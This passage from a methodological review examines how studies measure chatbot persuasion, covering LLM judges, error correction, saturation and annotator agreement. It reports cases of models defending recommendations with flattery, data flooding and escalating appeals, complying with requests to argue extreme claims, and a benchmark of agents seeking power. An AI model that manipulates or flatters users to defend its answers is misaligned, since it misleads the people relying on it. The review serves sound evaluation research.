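Poungpeth and colleagues conclude from these shifts that persuasion under instruction is very different from what chatbots do spontaneously, and that auditors should therefore study everyday conversations. If replies look quite different when a model is really trying to persuade, however, many of the ordinary replies may not have been attempts at persuasion.

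### Coding replies to people who push back

Another way to make the labels more meaningful is to code only replies to people who have expressed doubt. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues did this with Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers followed 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output, and logged 4,339 prompts. The abstract of Stackpole (2026), *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives a figure of 244 consultants. The 72 may be the ones among them who questioned the model.

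The researchers sorted GPT-4's tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility included showing calculations and apologising for an error while making it sound minor. Appeals to logic included precise-looking figures and comparisons based on data. Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant and saying "we".

The researchers found that the model usually defended its recommendation, and did so more forcefully as the consultants pushed back. It first added statistics, then apologized and used flattery, and finally used a wider mix of appeals. They call this "persuasion bombing".

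This design avoids part of the problem with Ana and Ben. The consultants doubted the model's recommendation, so the reasons it gave were arguments for that recommendation. The label "appeal to logic" is therefore much better evidence of persuasion in these replies than in an answer about gluten.

The categories are still very broad. If a consultant says the figures look wrong, GPT-4 can show its calculations, give new figures, apologise or agree, and each of these can count as an appeal. One of the examples of an appeal to emotion is "You are correct in your assessment", which an honest model would also write if the consultant was right. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds another tactic, flooding the user with data they didn't ask for. This could wear someone down, but a thorough answer to "Are you sure?" might also include data the user didn't ask for.

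Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, calls both the ancient scheme and the 2023 model dated. He also doubts that the task has a correct answer, and points out that a business student might also defend their approach against a professor. In his view, models told to "validate" an answer do what people do in that position.

The scheme's age doesn't seem to matter much, because a modern list of 40 techniques has the same trouble with ordinary explanation. The doubt about whether there was a single correct answer is more serious. Walsh describes GPT-4 as pushing its suggestions even when they were wrong, and if it did, that would be worrying however its replies were labelled. But if several brands were defensible choices, sticking to one of them could be reasonable. To find out, researchers could have people challenge correct answers as well as incorrect ones. A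 model that responds to evidence should give way more often when it is wrong, while one that merely defends its answers would resist about equally in both cases.

### Asking whether a reply attempts to persuade

Some researchers check whether a reply is an attempt to move the user towards a particular claim, rather than which techniques it uses. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, define a persuasion attempt as content whose apparent goal is to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. Their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), has 600 claims in six categories, ranging from harmless facts to calls for violence. A simulated user starts out doubting a claim, the tested model has instructions to argue for it, and an LLM judge decides whether the model's latest reply is an attempt to persuade the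 user of it.

The judge checks whether a reply argues for a specific claim, so it can reject one that is full of reasons. In one example, Qwen3-32b was instructed to argue for posing as a teenager online to exploit children, but it wrote about how police use fake profiles to catch offenders. That reply would probably get a "logical appeal" label under the 40-technique list, but the judge found no persuasion attempt because the reasons didn't support the claim.

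Kowal and colleagues also varied how hard they told a model to try to persuade, which provides a known-groups test of the judge. With two levels of effort, the judge identified the right one for 86% of GPT-4o's replies and 70% of those from a small Llama model. With three levels, it did so for 58% and 44%, and with a 100-point scale it almost never picked the right number. The judge may have been more accurate than these figures suggest, because the instructions ended by telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, even when the requested effort was zero. Some of the apparent errors could therefore be replies in which the model followed that last line.

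Three researchers labelled a sample of the same kind of replies by hand. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.76 for clearly harmful claims and 0.74 for harmless opinions, but only 0.41 for controversial claims and 0.15 for harmless facts. Kappa can be low just because most replies deserve the same label, so the 0.15 isn't conclusive. Still, it suggests that people have the most trouble recognising an attempt to persuade when the claim is true, which is also when persuasion is hardest to tell apart from explanation.

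In a version of the test without the instruction to persuade, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, measured how often a model makes such attempts by itself. They tested a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same categories of claim, again with a simulated user who began by doubting each one. In its first reply, the model attempted persuasion on:

- 91% of harmless facts
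- 78% of controversial claims
- 59% of harmless opinions
- 25% of claims about undermining human control of AI
- 23% of conspiracy theories
- 0% of clearly harmful claims

Unlike the any-technique rate, this measure can show large differences between topics. The rate is highest when chatbots tell people true things that they doubt. This counts as argument rather than explanation, but there is little cause for concern when a chatbot corrects someone who doubts that the Earth orbits the Sun.

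The 78% for controversial claims is stranger, because APE's controversial category consists of 50 pairs of opposing claims, such as "life begins at birth" and "life begins at conception". If the model attempted persuasion on 78 of these 100 claims, it must have argued for whichever side the user doubted on at least 28 of the 50 issues, which a model with a fixed political agenda wouldn't do.

A more likely explanation is that the model tends to present whichever view the user has left out. Chang and colleagues note that it typically gave balanced answers. In one example, the user says that abortion should not be illegal in all circumstances, and the model replies that this is a valid point but that others worry about abuses. The judge may well have counted many such replies as attempts to persuade. That is debatable, since raising the other side can change someone's mind, but most people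 who read that a chatbot tries to persuade its users on 78% of controversial claims would not picture replies like this.

The judge's instructions may add to this. In the original test, they begin with the statement that an AI assistant "has been tasked with persuading a user". If the version for unprompted replies kept this sentence, the judge was given a false premise that could lead it to see more attempts. Chang and colleagues recommend that future work check the judge against human labels.

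They also trained the model further on about 1,000 pairs of claims and arguments, all on harmless topics and none deliberately deceptive. The rate of persuasion attempts rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories and from 59% to 72% for harmless opinions. Since the training consisted of persuasive writing, this is another known-groups test that the measure at least partly passes.

For controversial claims, however, the rate stayed almost level, at 77%. According to Chang and colleagues, the trained model took firm positions where the original had been balanced, but it sometimes argued against the claim, which the test doesn't count. The rate therefore didn't reflect a clear increase in advocacy.

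Running the same model with and without instructions to persuade would be a more direct comparison. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public implementation of the test, includes both conditions. In the baseline, written by Kowal and colleagues, the model should help the user think about the topic without leading them towards any belief. If the judge still found many persuasion attempts in the baseline replies, it would probably be mistaking discussion for persuasion.

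The original test also shows large differences between models. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These results measure whether a model will try to persuade when asked, so they don't show how often it persuades people in everyday use.

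### Rating severity in real conversations

To study everyday use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. This is narrower than persuasion in some ways, but it also includes things that no list of persuasion techniques would, such as a user asking Claude to write every message to a romantic partner.

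One Claude model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe". On the scale for false beliefs, "none" means the AI gives accurate information, corrects misunderstandings and shows suitable humility about what it knows. "Mild" covers flattery and small errors the AI leaves uncorrected. "Moderate" includes biased information and support for questionable beliefs, and "severe" includes confirming a delusion or making things up.

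Ordinary explanation therefore scores zero on this scale. The explanation of how nicotine replacement works, which is a worked example of "logical appeal" in the other audit, would be rated "none" here as long as it was accurate. So would the three sentences about Ana's medicine.

With this scale, only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, had severe potential to create false beliefs. Severe potential was even rarer for value judgements and actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

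These figures are compatible with the 99.96% rate because one audit counted replies with any of 40 techniques, while the other counted whole conversations that reached a high level of possible harm. A chatbot could use a "logical appeal" in every reply and never distort anyone's beliefs. But the contrast shows that the rate an audit finds depends heavily on whether its coding scheme describes what an unobjectionable reply looks like.

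The low rates also have weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the judge's ratings fell within one severity level of a human rating, but this is a rather lenient standard on a four-level scale. A judge that rated every conversation as "mild" would meet it for all except the severe cases.

Small errors also matter more when severe cases are so rare. If the judge wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe ratings. Missed cases seem less important at the screening stage, which kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Correcting for the missing tenth would raise the severe rate from 0.076% to only about 0.084%.

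The scale could also miss subtle influence. McKenna's selective historian ought to be rated "moderate" for biased information, but the judge could detect the bias only by identifying the facts the historian had left out, which the conversation would not reveal.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened, such as when a user acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations and of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to return and tell it.

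## Why the share of flagged replies approaches 100 percent

The share of replies flagged for at least one technique depends on how many labels the scheme contains, how long the replies are, and what the replies are like. Either a large number of labels or long replies can push the share close to 100%. When a scheme is designed to detect something rare, however, most of the texts flagged may be false alarms.

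### The number of labels

Suppose a judge reads texts that contain no persuasion at all, and for each label on its list it has a small probability f of wrongly seeing that technique. The chance that it correctly withholds one label is 1 − f. If its mistakes on different labels are independent, the chance that it withholds all K labels is (1 − f)^K, so the share of these empty texts that get at least one label is:

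1 − (1 − f)^K

With 40 labels, a false positive rate of 2% per label flags 55% of the empty texts, and a rate of 5% flags 87%. Shorter lists do much better, as the formula shows for three of the list sizes that Bozdag and colleagues describe:

| False positive rate per label | 8 labels | 22 labels | 40 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 20% | 33% |
| 2% | 15% | 36% | 55% |
| 5% | 34% | 68% | 87% |

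Mistakes of this kind alone probably don't explain the audit's 99.96%. With 40 independent labels, f would have to be about 18%, so the judge would mark an average of about seven nonexistent techniques per empty reply. That seems implausible for a model that marked fewer techniques than the experts did in early trials.

The formula also applies to correct labels, with each label's own rate in place of f. In the audit, the four most common labels appeared in 68.9%, 34.3%, 21.3% and 19.6% of replies. If these four were independent, 87% of replies would contain at least one of them, and the other 31 techniques the judge found would only have to account for the rest.

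Real labels are rarely independent, so the share of texts wrongly flagged can be far from the 55% expected under independence. With 40 labels that each have a 2% false positive rate, the share would be 2% if all the mistakes fell on the same texts, and 80% if no two fell on the same text. A judge's mistakes probably cluster to some extent, since a text that merely sounds forceful may attract several wrong labels at once, so 55% may be too high.

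The labels in the audit seem to be spread across different replies instead of clustered in the same ones. Poungpeth and colleagues found "encouragement" in 53.1% of replies about mental health, where "logical appeal" was much less common than in the other three forums. When one technique is common where another is rare, fewer replies have none, and the share with at least one is higher than it would be if the techniques occurred independently.

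Capping the number of labels per reply doesn't reduce the share of replies that are flagged. If a judge can name at most three techniques, a reply with seven gets three labels and still counts as flagged. The cap does lower the rates of individual labels, and it makes the number of labels per reply less informative because a reply with three techniques looks the same as one with seven. It could raise the share of flagged replies if the judge treated three as a quota, although the audit's instructions explicitly allowed fewer.

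### The length of the reply

The same formula applies to sentences. If each sentence has a 15% chance of receiving a label, independently of the others, a three-sentence reply has a 39% chance of containing at least one label. A 20-sentence reply has a 96% chance, even though its sentences are no more persuasive.

Length could account for some of the gap between chatbots and people. In the audit, 63.4% of human comments contained a technique. If every sentence was equally likely to be labeled, whoever wrote it, and texts within each group were all the same length, the chatbots' replies would have to be about eight times as long as the comments to produce the two rates. That ratio is conceivable. Poungpeth and colleagues chose their prompting method partly because it produced long replies with bullet points, which they considered realistic. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, though,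 because people and chatbots also used different techniques.

Coding larger units, such as whole conversations, also raises the flagged share. If 40% of replies contain a technique, and replies are independent, more than 99% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one.

Raw counts can also mislead, because they can reflect how active a model is. *ElecTwit* (2026) had LLM agents take part in simulated elections on a social media platform, and a separate model found 125,254 uses of persuasion techniques in 11 games. Some models had far more uses than others, but the paper attributes this mainly to how active they were on the platform, not to a greater tendency to persuade.

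### What saturation destroys

A researcher might test whether techniques change minds by correlating whether a reply contains a technique with whether its reader changed their mind. Suppose half of the readers did. The correlation is highest when no one who read a reply without a technique changed their mind. If p is the share of replies with a technique, this maximum correlation is √((1 − p)/p).

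When half of the replies contain a technique, this ceiling is 1. It falls to 0.33 when 90% of them do, 0.10 at 99%, and 0.02 at 99.96%. At 99.96%, the researcher would need about 20,000 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship, even if nobody changed their mind without reading a reply that contained a technique.

Individual labels leave much more room, with a ceiling of 0.67 for "logical appeal". The audit's data could therefore still be useful for studying particular techniques, even though the headline rate is not.

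### Rare targets

A researcher could instead look only for something clearly objectionable, such as manipulation. Suppose 1% of conversations contain it, and the judge flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 contain manipulation, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 that don't. In total, it flags 1,080 conversations (10.8%), and only 90 of those flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%.

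If the researcher tested the same judge on a sample in which half of the conversations were manipulative, its precision would be 90%. A good result on such a sample is therefore weak evidence of how many flags will be right in everyday use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how much precision can vary with the choice of sample. An automatic scorer checked whether models made unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. For replies to a neutral follow-up question, its precision was 67% in a sample with many difficult cases and 96% in a balanced one.

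Small error rates matter more when the target is rarer. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Pinterest uses to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to such content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. (Severe cases in the study of Claude conversations were about this rare.) They therefore write the LLM judge's instructions mainly to minimise false positives, and they check any sudden rise in the measured rate before trusting it.

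### Correcting the rate

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true rate from the observed rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for use with medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges.

The observed rate is the sum of correct and false flags:

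observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the manipulation example, the corrected rate is (0.108 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.008 / 0.8, or 1%. The correction recovers the right rate but doesn't identify which 90 of the 1,080 flagged conversations contain manipulation.

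When the target is common, correcting for classifier error may hardly change the estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and it flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. The corrected rate is 26.5%, because the missed cases and false alarms almost cancel out. If only 1% of the add-ons had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged about 6.6%.

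The correction matters most when the target behaviour is rare, but that is also when small errors in the estimated specificity distort it most. In the manipulation example, if the researcher estimates the specificity at 91% when it is really 90%, the corrected rate is 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. If they estimate it at 89%, the corrected rate is below zero. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 3,500 conversations without manipulation. *SysAdmin* (2026), which tests whether AI agents seek power, applied the correction to a similarly rare behaviour. Its judge flagged 51 of about 2,800 runs. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 55 would produce that many flags even if no agent had ever sought power.

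A poor judge also makes the corrected rate unstable, whatever the base rate. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Any error in the numerator is divided by J, so a J of 0.1 makes it ten times larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that the corrected rate can be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one.

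In the extreme case of saturation, a judge marks everything as positive and, as Lee and colleagues point out, reports 100% whatever the true rate is. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so J is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Correction can also fail when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that check customer transactions handled by AI agents, describes a set of conversations where this happened. No correction could recover the true rate from that zero, because the judge missed most defects elsewhere. The paper also warns against mixing units, so a per-reply observed rate needs per-reply sensitivity and specificity.

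The audit's 99.96% can't be properly corrected, because estimating the judge's specificity requires more replies without a persuasion technique than the experts' sample contained. Even a perfect correction would remove only the judge's mistakes, leaving the experts' own rate of around 98%.

### Correcting with a sample of human labels

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The researcher runs the judge on every text and has people label a random sample. The estimate is the judge's overall rate plus the human rate minus the judge's rate in the sample. If the judge flags 10.8% of all conversations, and in the sample the judge flags 10.8% and people flag 1%, the estimate is 10.8% + (1% − 10.8%) = 1%.

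Correcting the estimate by the average difference between the judge's and people's labels works only if the sample resembles the full collection. Suppose the researcher chose a sample in which half of the conversations were manipulative, to get plenty of examples. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag half of them, and so would people. The average difference would be zero, and the estimate would stay at 10.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 1%, because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in the sample and the full collection. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

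The assumption that a judge has the same error rates for every model can also fail. Fiedler had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers. A refined version of prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points. An audit that ranks chatbots by how often they persuade could get the order wrong in the same way if its judge were less reliable on some chatbots' styles.

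For rare behaviour, the judge may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues compare the Rogan-Gladen correction with estimating the rate directly from a random sample labelled by people. By their formula, with the same number of human labels, correcting the labels of a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 1%, the corrected estimate has roughly 14 times the variance of the human one. The refined version of prediction-powered inference handles rare behaviour better because it gives the judge less weight when its labels add little information.

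### Alternatives to counting flagged replies

Researchers can also replace the any-technique rate with a measure that is less likely to saturate, but each alternative depends on its own assumption.

Reporting the number of labels per 100 words stops long replies from looking persuasive just because they are long, but it assumes that length itself doesn't contribute to persuasion. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), longer messages were generally better at changing other LLMs' answers, so dividing by length could remove a real effect. However, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) studied people and found that the length of a chatbot's answers didn't predict how much participants' confidence changed. Neither result is conclusive, because LLMs may not respond the way people do, and length in the second study varied along with the features the researchers were testing.

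The audit's cap of three labels per reply would also distort a rate per 100 words. The rate could reach 10 for a 30-word reply but only 1 for a 300-word reply.

Severity ratings, like the scale from "none" to "severe" that Sharma and colleagues used, record degree instead of a yes-or-no answer. They depend on raters agreeing on where one level ends and the next begins. They lose much of their advantage if researchers report only the share of replies above some cut-off. With a low cut-off, nearly every reply may be flagged, and with a high one, most of the flagged cases may be false positives. Reporting how many replies fall at each level is safer.

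Comparing replies with a neutral control text is the most direct way to account for labels that ordinary explanation also triggers. A researcher could code encyclopedia entries on the same subjects as a chatbot's answers, then report only how much more often each label appears in the answers. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study in which one AI agent tries to sway another, does something similar by reporting each technique's frequency alongside its difference from a baseline. It found appeals to authority in 87% of the persuasion transcripts.

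Subtracting the flag rate for control texts from the rate for chatbot replies cancels the false positives if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of text. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, sets out the algebra. The result is the true difference multiplied by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If 30% of chatbot replies and 10% of control texts really contain a technique, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity will flag 34% and 18%. The measured difference of 16 points reflects a real difference but understates its true size of 20 points.

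Crayton's study shows how differing error rates can distort a comparison. The scorer looked accurate overall, but its false positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the prompt. Unsupported claims seemed to rise by 9.3 percentage points when a follow-up message expressed confidence in the model's knowledge instead of being neutral. With a second LLM as the reference, the rise was only 2.3 points, and its interval included zero. Persuasion judges could easily have the same problem, because a forceful tone may lead them to flag techniques that aren't there, and replies written to persuade are more likely to be forceful than encyclopedia entries.

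The control text also has to be neutral. If all language persuades, no neutral text exists, and the excess over the control measures only how much more persuasive one text is than another.

### Pairwise comparison

Some researchers ask annotators only for that relative judgement. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) argue that people find it much easier to say which of two texts is more persuasive than to assign fine categories or grade severity. They collected 2,697 pairs, each consisting of a short text and an LLM's rewrite of it. For each pair, three annotators chose the text with more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy.

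Having annotators compare two texts gives a score from −3 to +3. This score can't saturate the way the share of replies flagged for at least one technique does, because annotators have to rank one text below the other. Agreement between annotators was fairly good (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, where 1 is perfect). The scores also reflected more than length. A model that Pauli and colleagues trained to predict them reached a correlation of 0.845, compared with 0.388 for the difference in length alone.

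The pairs also allow a known-groups test, because the LLMs were told to make half of the texts more persuasive and half less. Annotators' choices matched these instructions closely for texts meant to be less persuasive, but less well for texts meant to be more persuasive. For Reddit debating forum posts meant to be more persuasive, agreement was no better than chance.

When Pauli and colleagues asked LLMs simply to paraphrase texts, the results were usually less persuasive than the originals. This can be consistent with an audit that found persuasion in nearly every reply, because the originals included clickbait, propaganda and campaign debates, which had plenty of persuasive language to tone down.

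The main assumption is that annotators agree on what "more persuasive" means. An average score near zero can mean that the texts are equally persuasive or that the annotators disagreed. Because annotators had no neutral option, they would have had to pick a winner even between two texts with no persuasive language, such as weather reports. Pauli and colleagues define persuasive language as a style that aims to influence the reader, whether or not it succeeds, so the scores don't measure whether a text influenced its readers.

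A follow-up, *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026), combines pairwise comparison with technique labels. The researchers asked 13 LLMs for persuasive messages and arguments, changing only whether the intended reader was male or female. An LLM judge then compared each pair on 19 categories, including appeals to emotion, authority and scarcity, and this time it could answer that there was no difference. Texts for women were warmer and more emotional, while those for men were more direct and relied more on logic. A test in 16 languages found broadly the same pattern, but it used only GPT-5-mini.

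The judge scored every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed, so that averaging the two scores cancels any constant preference for the first text. For example, if the judge always adds one point in favour of the first text and the two texts are equal, text A scores +1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, which averages to zero. The researchers also rescored one model's texts with a different LLM as judge. The sizes of the differences across the 19 categories correlated between the two judges at 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments.

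One of the follow-up's statistics has a milder version of the many-labels problem. To compare models, the researchers add up the absolute differences in all 19 categories. Random differences can't cancel out, so the sum will be above zero even for a model that treats men and women identically, and it will grow as researchers add categories.

All the texts in the follow-up came from requests to persuade, so its results can't show whether a chatbot's ordinary answers are persuasive. But researchers could apply the same method to those answers by pairing each one with a neutral explanation of similar length. They would still need people to check the judge's choices, especially when both texts simply explain something.

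## Agreement between human annotators

Correcting for an LLM judge's mistakes requires human labels for comparison. If two careful people label the same reply differently, the judge's measured error rate depends on whose label the researchers use. Studies of propaganda and persuasion have recorded such disagreements since well before chatbots became common.

### Kappa when nearly every reply is flagged

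Suppose two annotators read the same 100 chatbot replies and mark the ones that contain a persuasion technique. Both mark the same 96 replies, and each marks two more that the other doesn't. Their raw agreement is 96%.

That sounds excellent, but each annotator marked 98% of the replies, and two people who mark that many will nearly always agree even if they choose at random. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

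kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each kept their own rate of marking but picked replies at random. They would both mark a reply 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time and both leave it unmarked 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, for a total of 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these annotators agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows more than two annotators, is also about −0.02.

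The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a measure called AC1 to avoid results like this. It uses the same formula but assumes that annotators guess only on hard cases, and that hard cases are rare when nearly every reply gets the same label. If p is the average share of replies marked, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), which is only 3.9% here, so AC1 is about 0.96.

The table compares this case with two others:

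| Both mark | Only one marks | Neither marks | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4 | 0 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 96 | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 4 | 48 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the second row, each annotator marks one fewer reply, and kappa rises from −0.02 to 0.66. When nearly every reply is marked, kappa depends on a handful of replies. In the third row, where about half of the replies are marked, the two measures give similar results.

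Neither the kappa of −0.02 nor the AC1 of 0.96 measures whether the annotators can recognise persuasion. Kappa is low because they never agreed that a reply had no technique, but there may have been no such replies. AC1 is high, but two people who each flagged 98 replies at random would also average about 0.96. Even perfect agreement wouldn't establish validity, since annotators could also agree perfectly when using the scheme that flags the word "because".

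### Combining scores for many labels

A scheme with 40 labels also needs a way to combine 40 agreement scores. Micro-averaging pools all the decisions, so common labels dominate the result. Macro-averaging calculates a score for each label and takes the mean, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Suppose one label accounts for 910 of 1,000 uses and annotators agree on 90% of them, while nine rare labels have ten uses each and annotators agree on 20% of those. The micro average is 84% and the macro average is 27%. The macro average is the better measure of how reliable a typical label is.

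Pooling can even produce a kappa well above zero when annotators agree only by chance. Suppose two annotators don't read the replies but know that one label is common and another is rare, so each assigns the first to a random 90% of replies and the second to a random 10%. They agree 82% of the time on each label, exactly as chance predicts, so kappa is zero. If a researcher pools the two labels, half of all the decisions are "yes", chance agreement falls to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.64. This may partly explain why the two experts in the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues had a higher kappa for pooled labels than for the average label.

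### Independent and consolidated labels

Annotators often label texts separately and then meet to agree on final, "consolidated" labels. Many researchers report how well each annotator matches these final labels. This figure is usually higher than the agreement between annotators, because each annotator's own labels helped determine the final ones. For example, if two annotators agree on 60 of 100 texts and adopt each annotator's label for 20 of the other 40, each will match the final labels on 80 texts.

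*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports both kinds of figure. Professional annotators marked passages in 451 news articles that used any of 18 propaganda techniques. The researchers chose techniques that people could judge from the article alone, so they left out "card stacking", the selective use of facts, which can't be spotted without other sources.

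Agreement was still low. The researchers measured it with gamma, which accounts for where each marked passage starts and ends and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34 for choosing the same passages, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. Da San Martino and colleagues consider these values low even though gamma is a strict measure. When they compared the four annotators' labels with the consolidated labels, the scores for choosing passages ranged from 0.42 to 0.76.

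Discussion can also raise agreement between annotators. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) had three people classify news articles as propaganda or not. Kappa was 0.62 for one pair and 0.60 for another, and rose to 0.87 and 0.84 after the annotators discussed their disagreements and labelled the articles again.

Later propaganda datasets cover other kinds of text and other languages. Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) labelled 950 English memes with 22 techniques for the research competition *SemEval-2021 Task 6*. *UkrMeme* (2026) applied the same 22 techniques to 200 Ukrainian memes. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) labelled about 48,000 pieces of Arabic and English news and social media text with 23 techniques. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023) covers posts that mix languages.

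| Collection | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dimitrov and colleagues | Each of three annotators with the consolidated labels | Alpha 0.56, 0.83 and 0.91 |
| *UkrMeme* | Two independent annotators | Alpha 0.41 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | Individual annotators with the consolidated labels | Gamma 0.546 (Arabic) and 0.535 (English) |
| *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* | Two annotators | Alpha 0.76 |

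The choice of comparison may matter a lot, as the two sets of memes show. The average alpha for the English memes is 0.77, almost twice the figure for the Ukrainian ones, although the list of techniques is the same. Consolidation may not explain the whole gap, since the memes and the exact version of alpha also differed. Annotators of the English memes also had the advantage of seeing the consolidated labels for a meme's text when they labelled the whole meme.

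The figures for *ProBel* show no sign of improvement since 2019. Its 0.535 is well above the 2019 figure of 0.30, but the fair comparison is with the 2019 annotators' match to their own consolidated labels, which averaged about 0.63. The posts that mix languages are an exception, with an alpha of 0.76 between two annotators. The most common label in those posts was "loaded language", which usually covered only a word or two, and annotators may find it easier to agree on single words than on whole arguments.

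Verbal descriptions of agreement are best ignored. Dimitrov and colleagues call their figures "moderate to substantial", while *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) calls the same figures "moderate to perfect".

### Which judgements people agree on

People seem to agree better on whether a text is propaganda than on which techniques it uses. In *UkrMeme*, kappa was 0.776 for the label "no propaganda" but averaged only 0.404 across labels. Jose and colleagues found a similar pattern when three experts read 200 articles written by the LLM Llama 3.1. Alpha was 0.83 for whether an article was propaganda. For individual techniques, kappa for the two pairs of annotators was:

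| Technique | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Loaded language | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Name-calling | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Doubt | 0.46 | 0.30 |

These scores somewhat overstate agreement, because they compare how many times each annotator found a technique in an article. Two annotators who each marked three appeals to fear would count as agreeing fully even if they had marked different sentences.

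The 0.83 is encouraging, but it comes from an easy test. The researchers had asked Llama for either a neutral news article or an extreme, one-sided one that aimed to manipulate the reader in an urgent tone. Few ordinary chatbot replies resemble the extreme articles. The three experts had also discussed their disagreements while working together on the earlier set of articles, so people who had never met might agree less.

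Kappa can also be low when a technique is rare. *UkrMeme* reports a kappa of just 0.149 for "loaded language" and attributes it to the label's very low prevalence rather than poor annotation. That explanation is only partly reassuring. Suppose two annotators each find loaded language in six of 200 memes but have only one of those memes in common. They agree on 95% of the memes because the technique is rare, but they disagree about ten of the 11 memes that either of them marked, and kappa is about 0.14. The label's rarity is also odd, since it applied to about half of the English memes. Ukrainian memes may use less emotional language, or the annotators may have set a higher bar for it.

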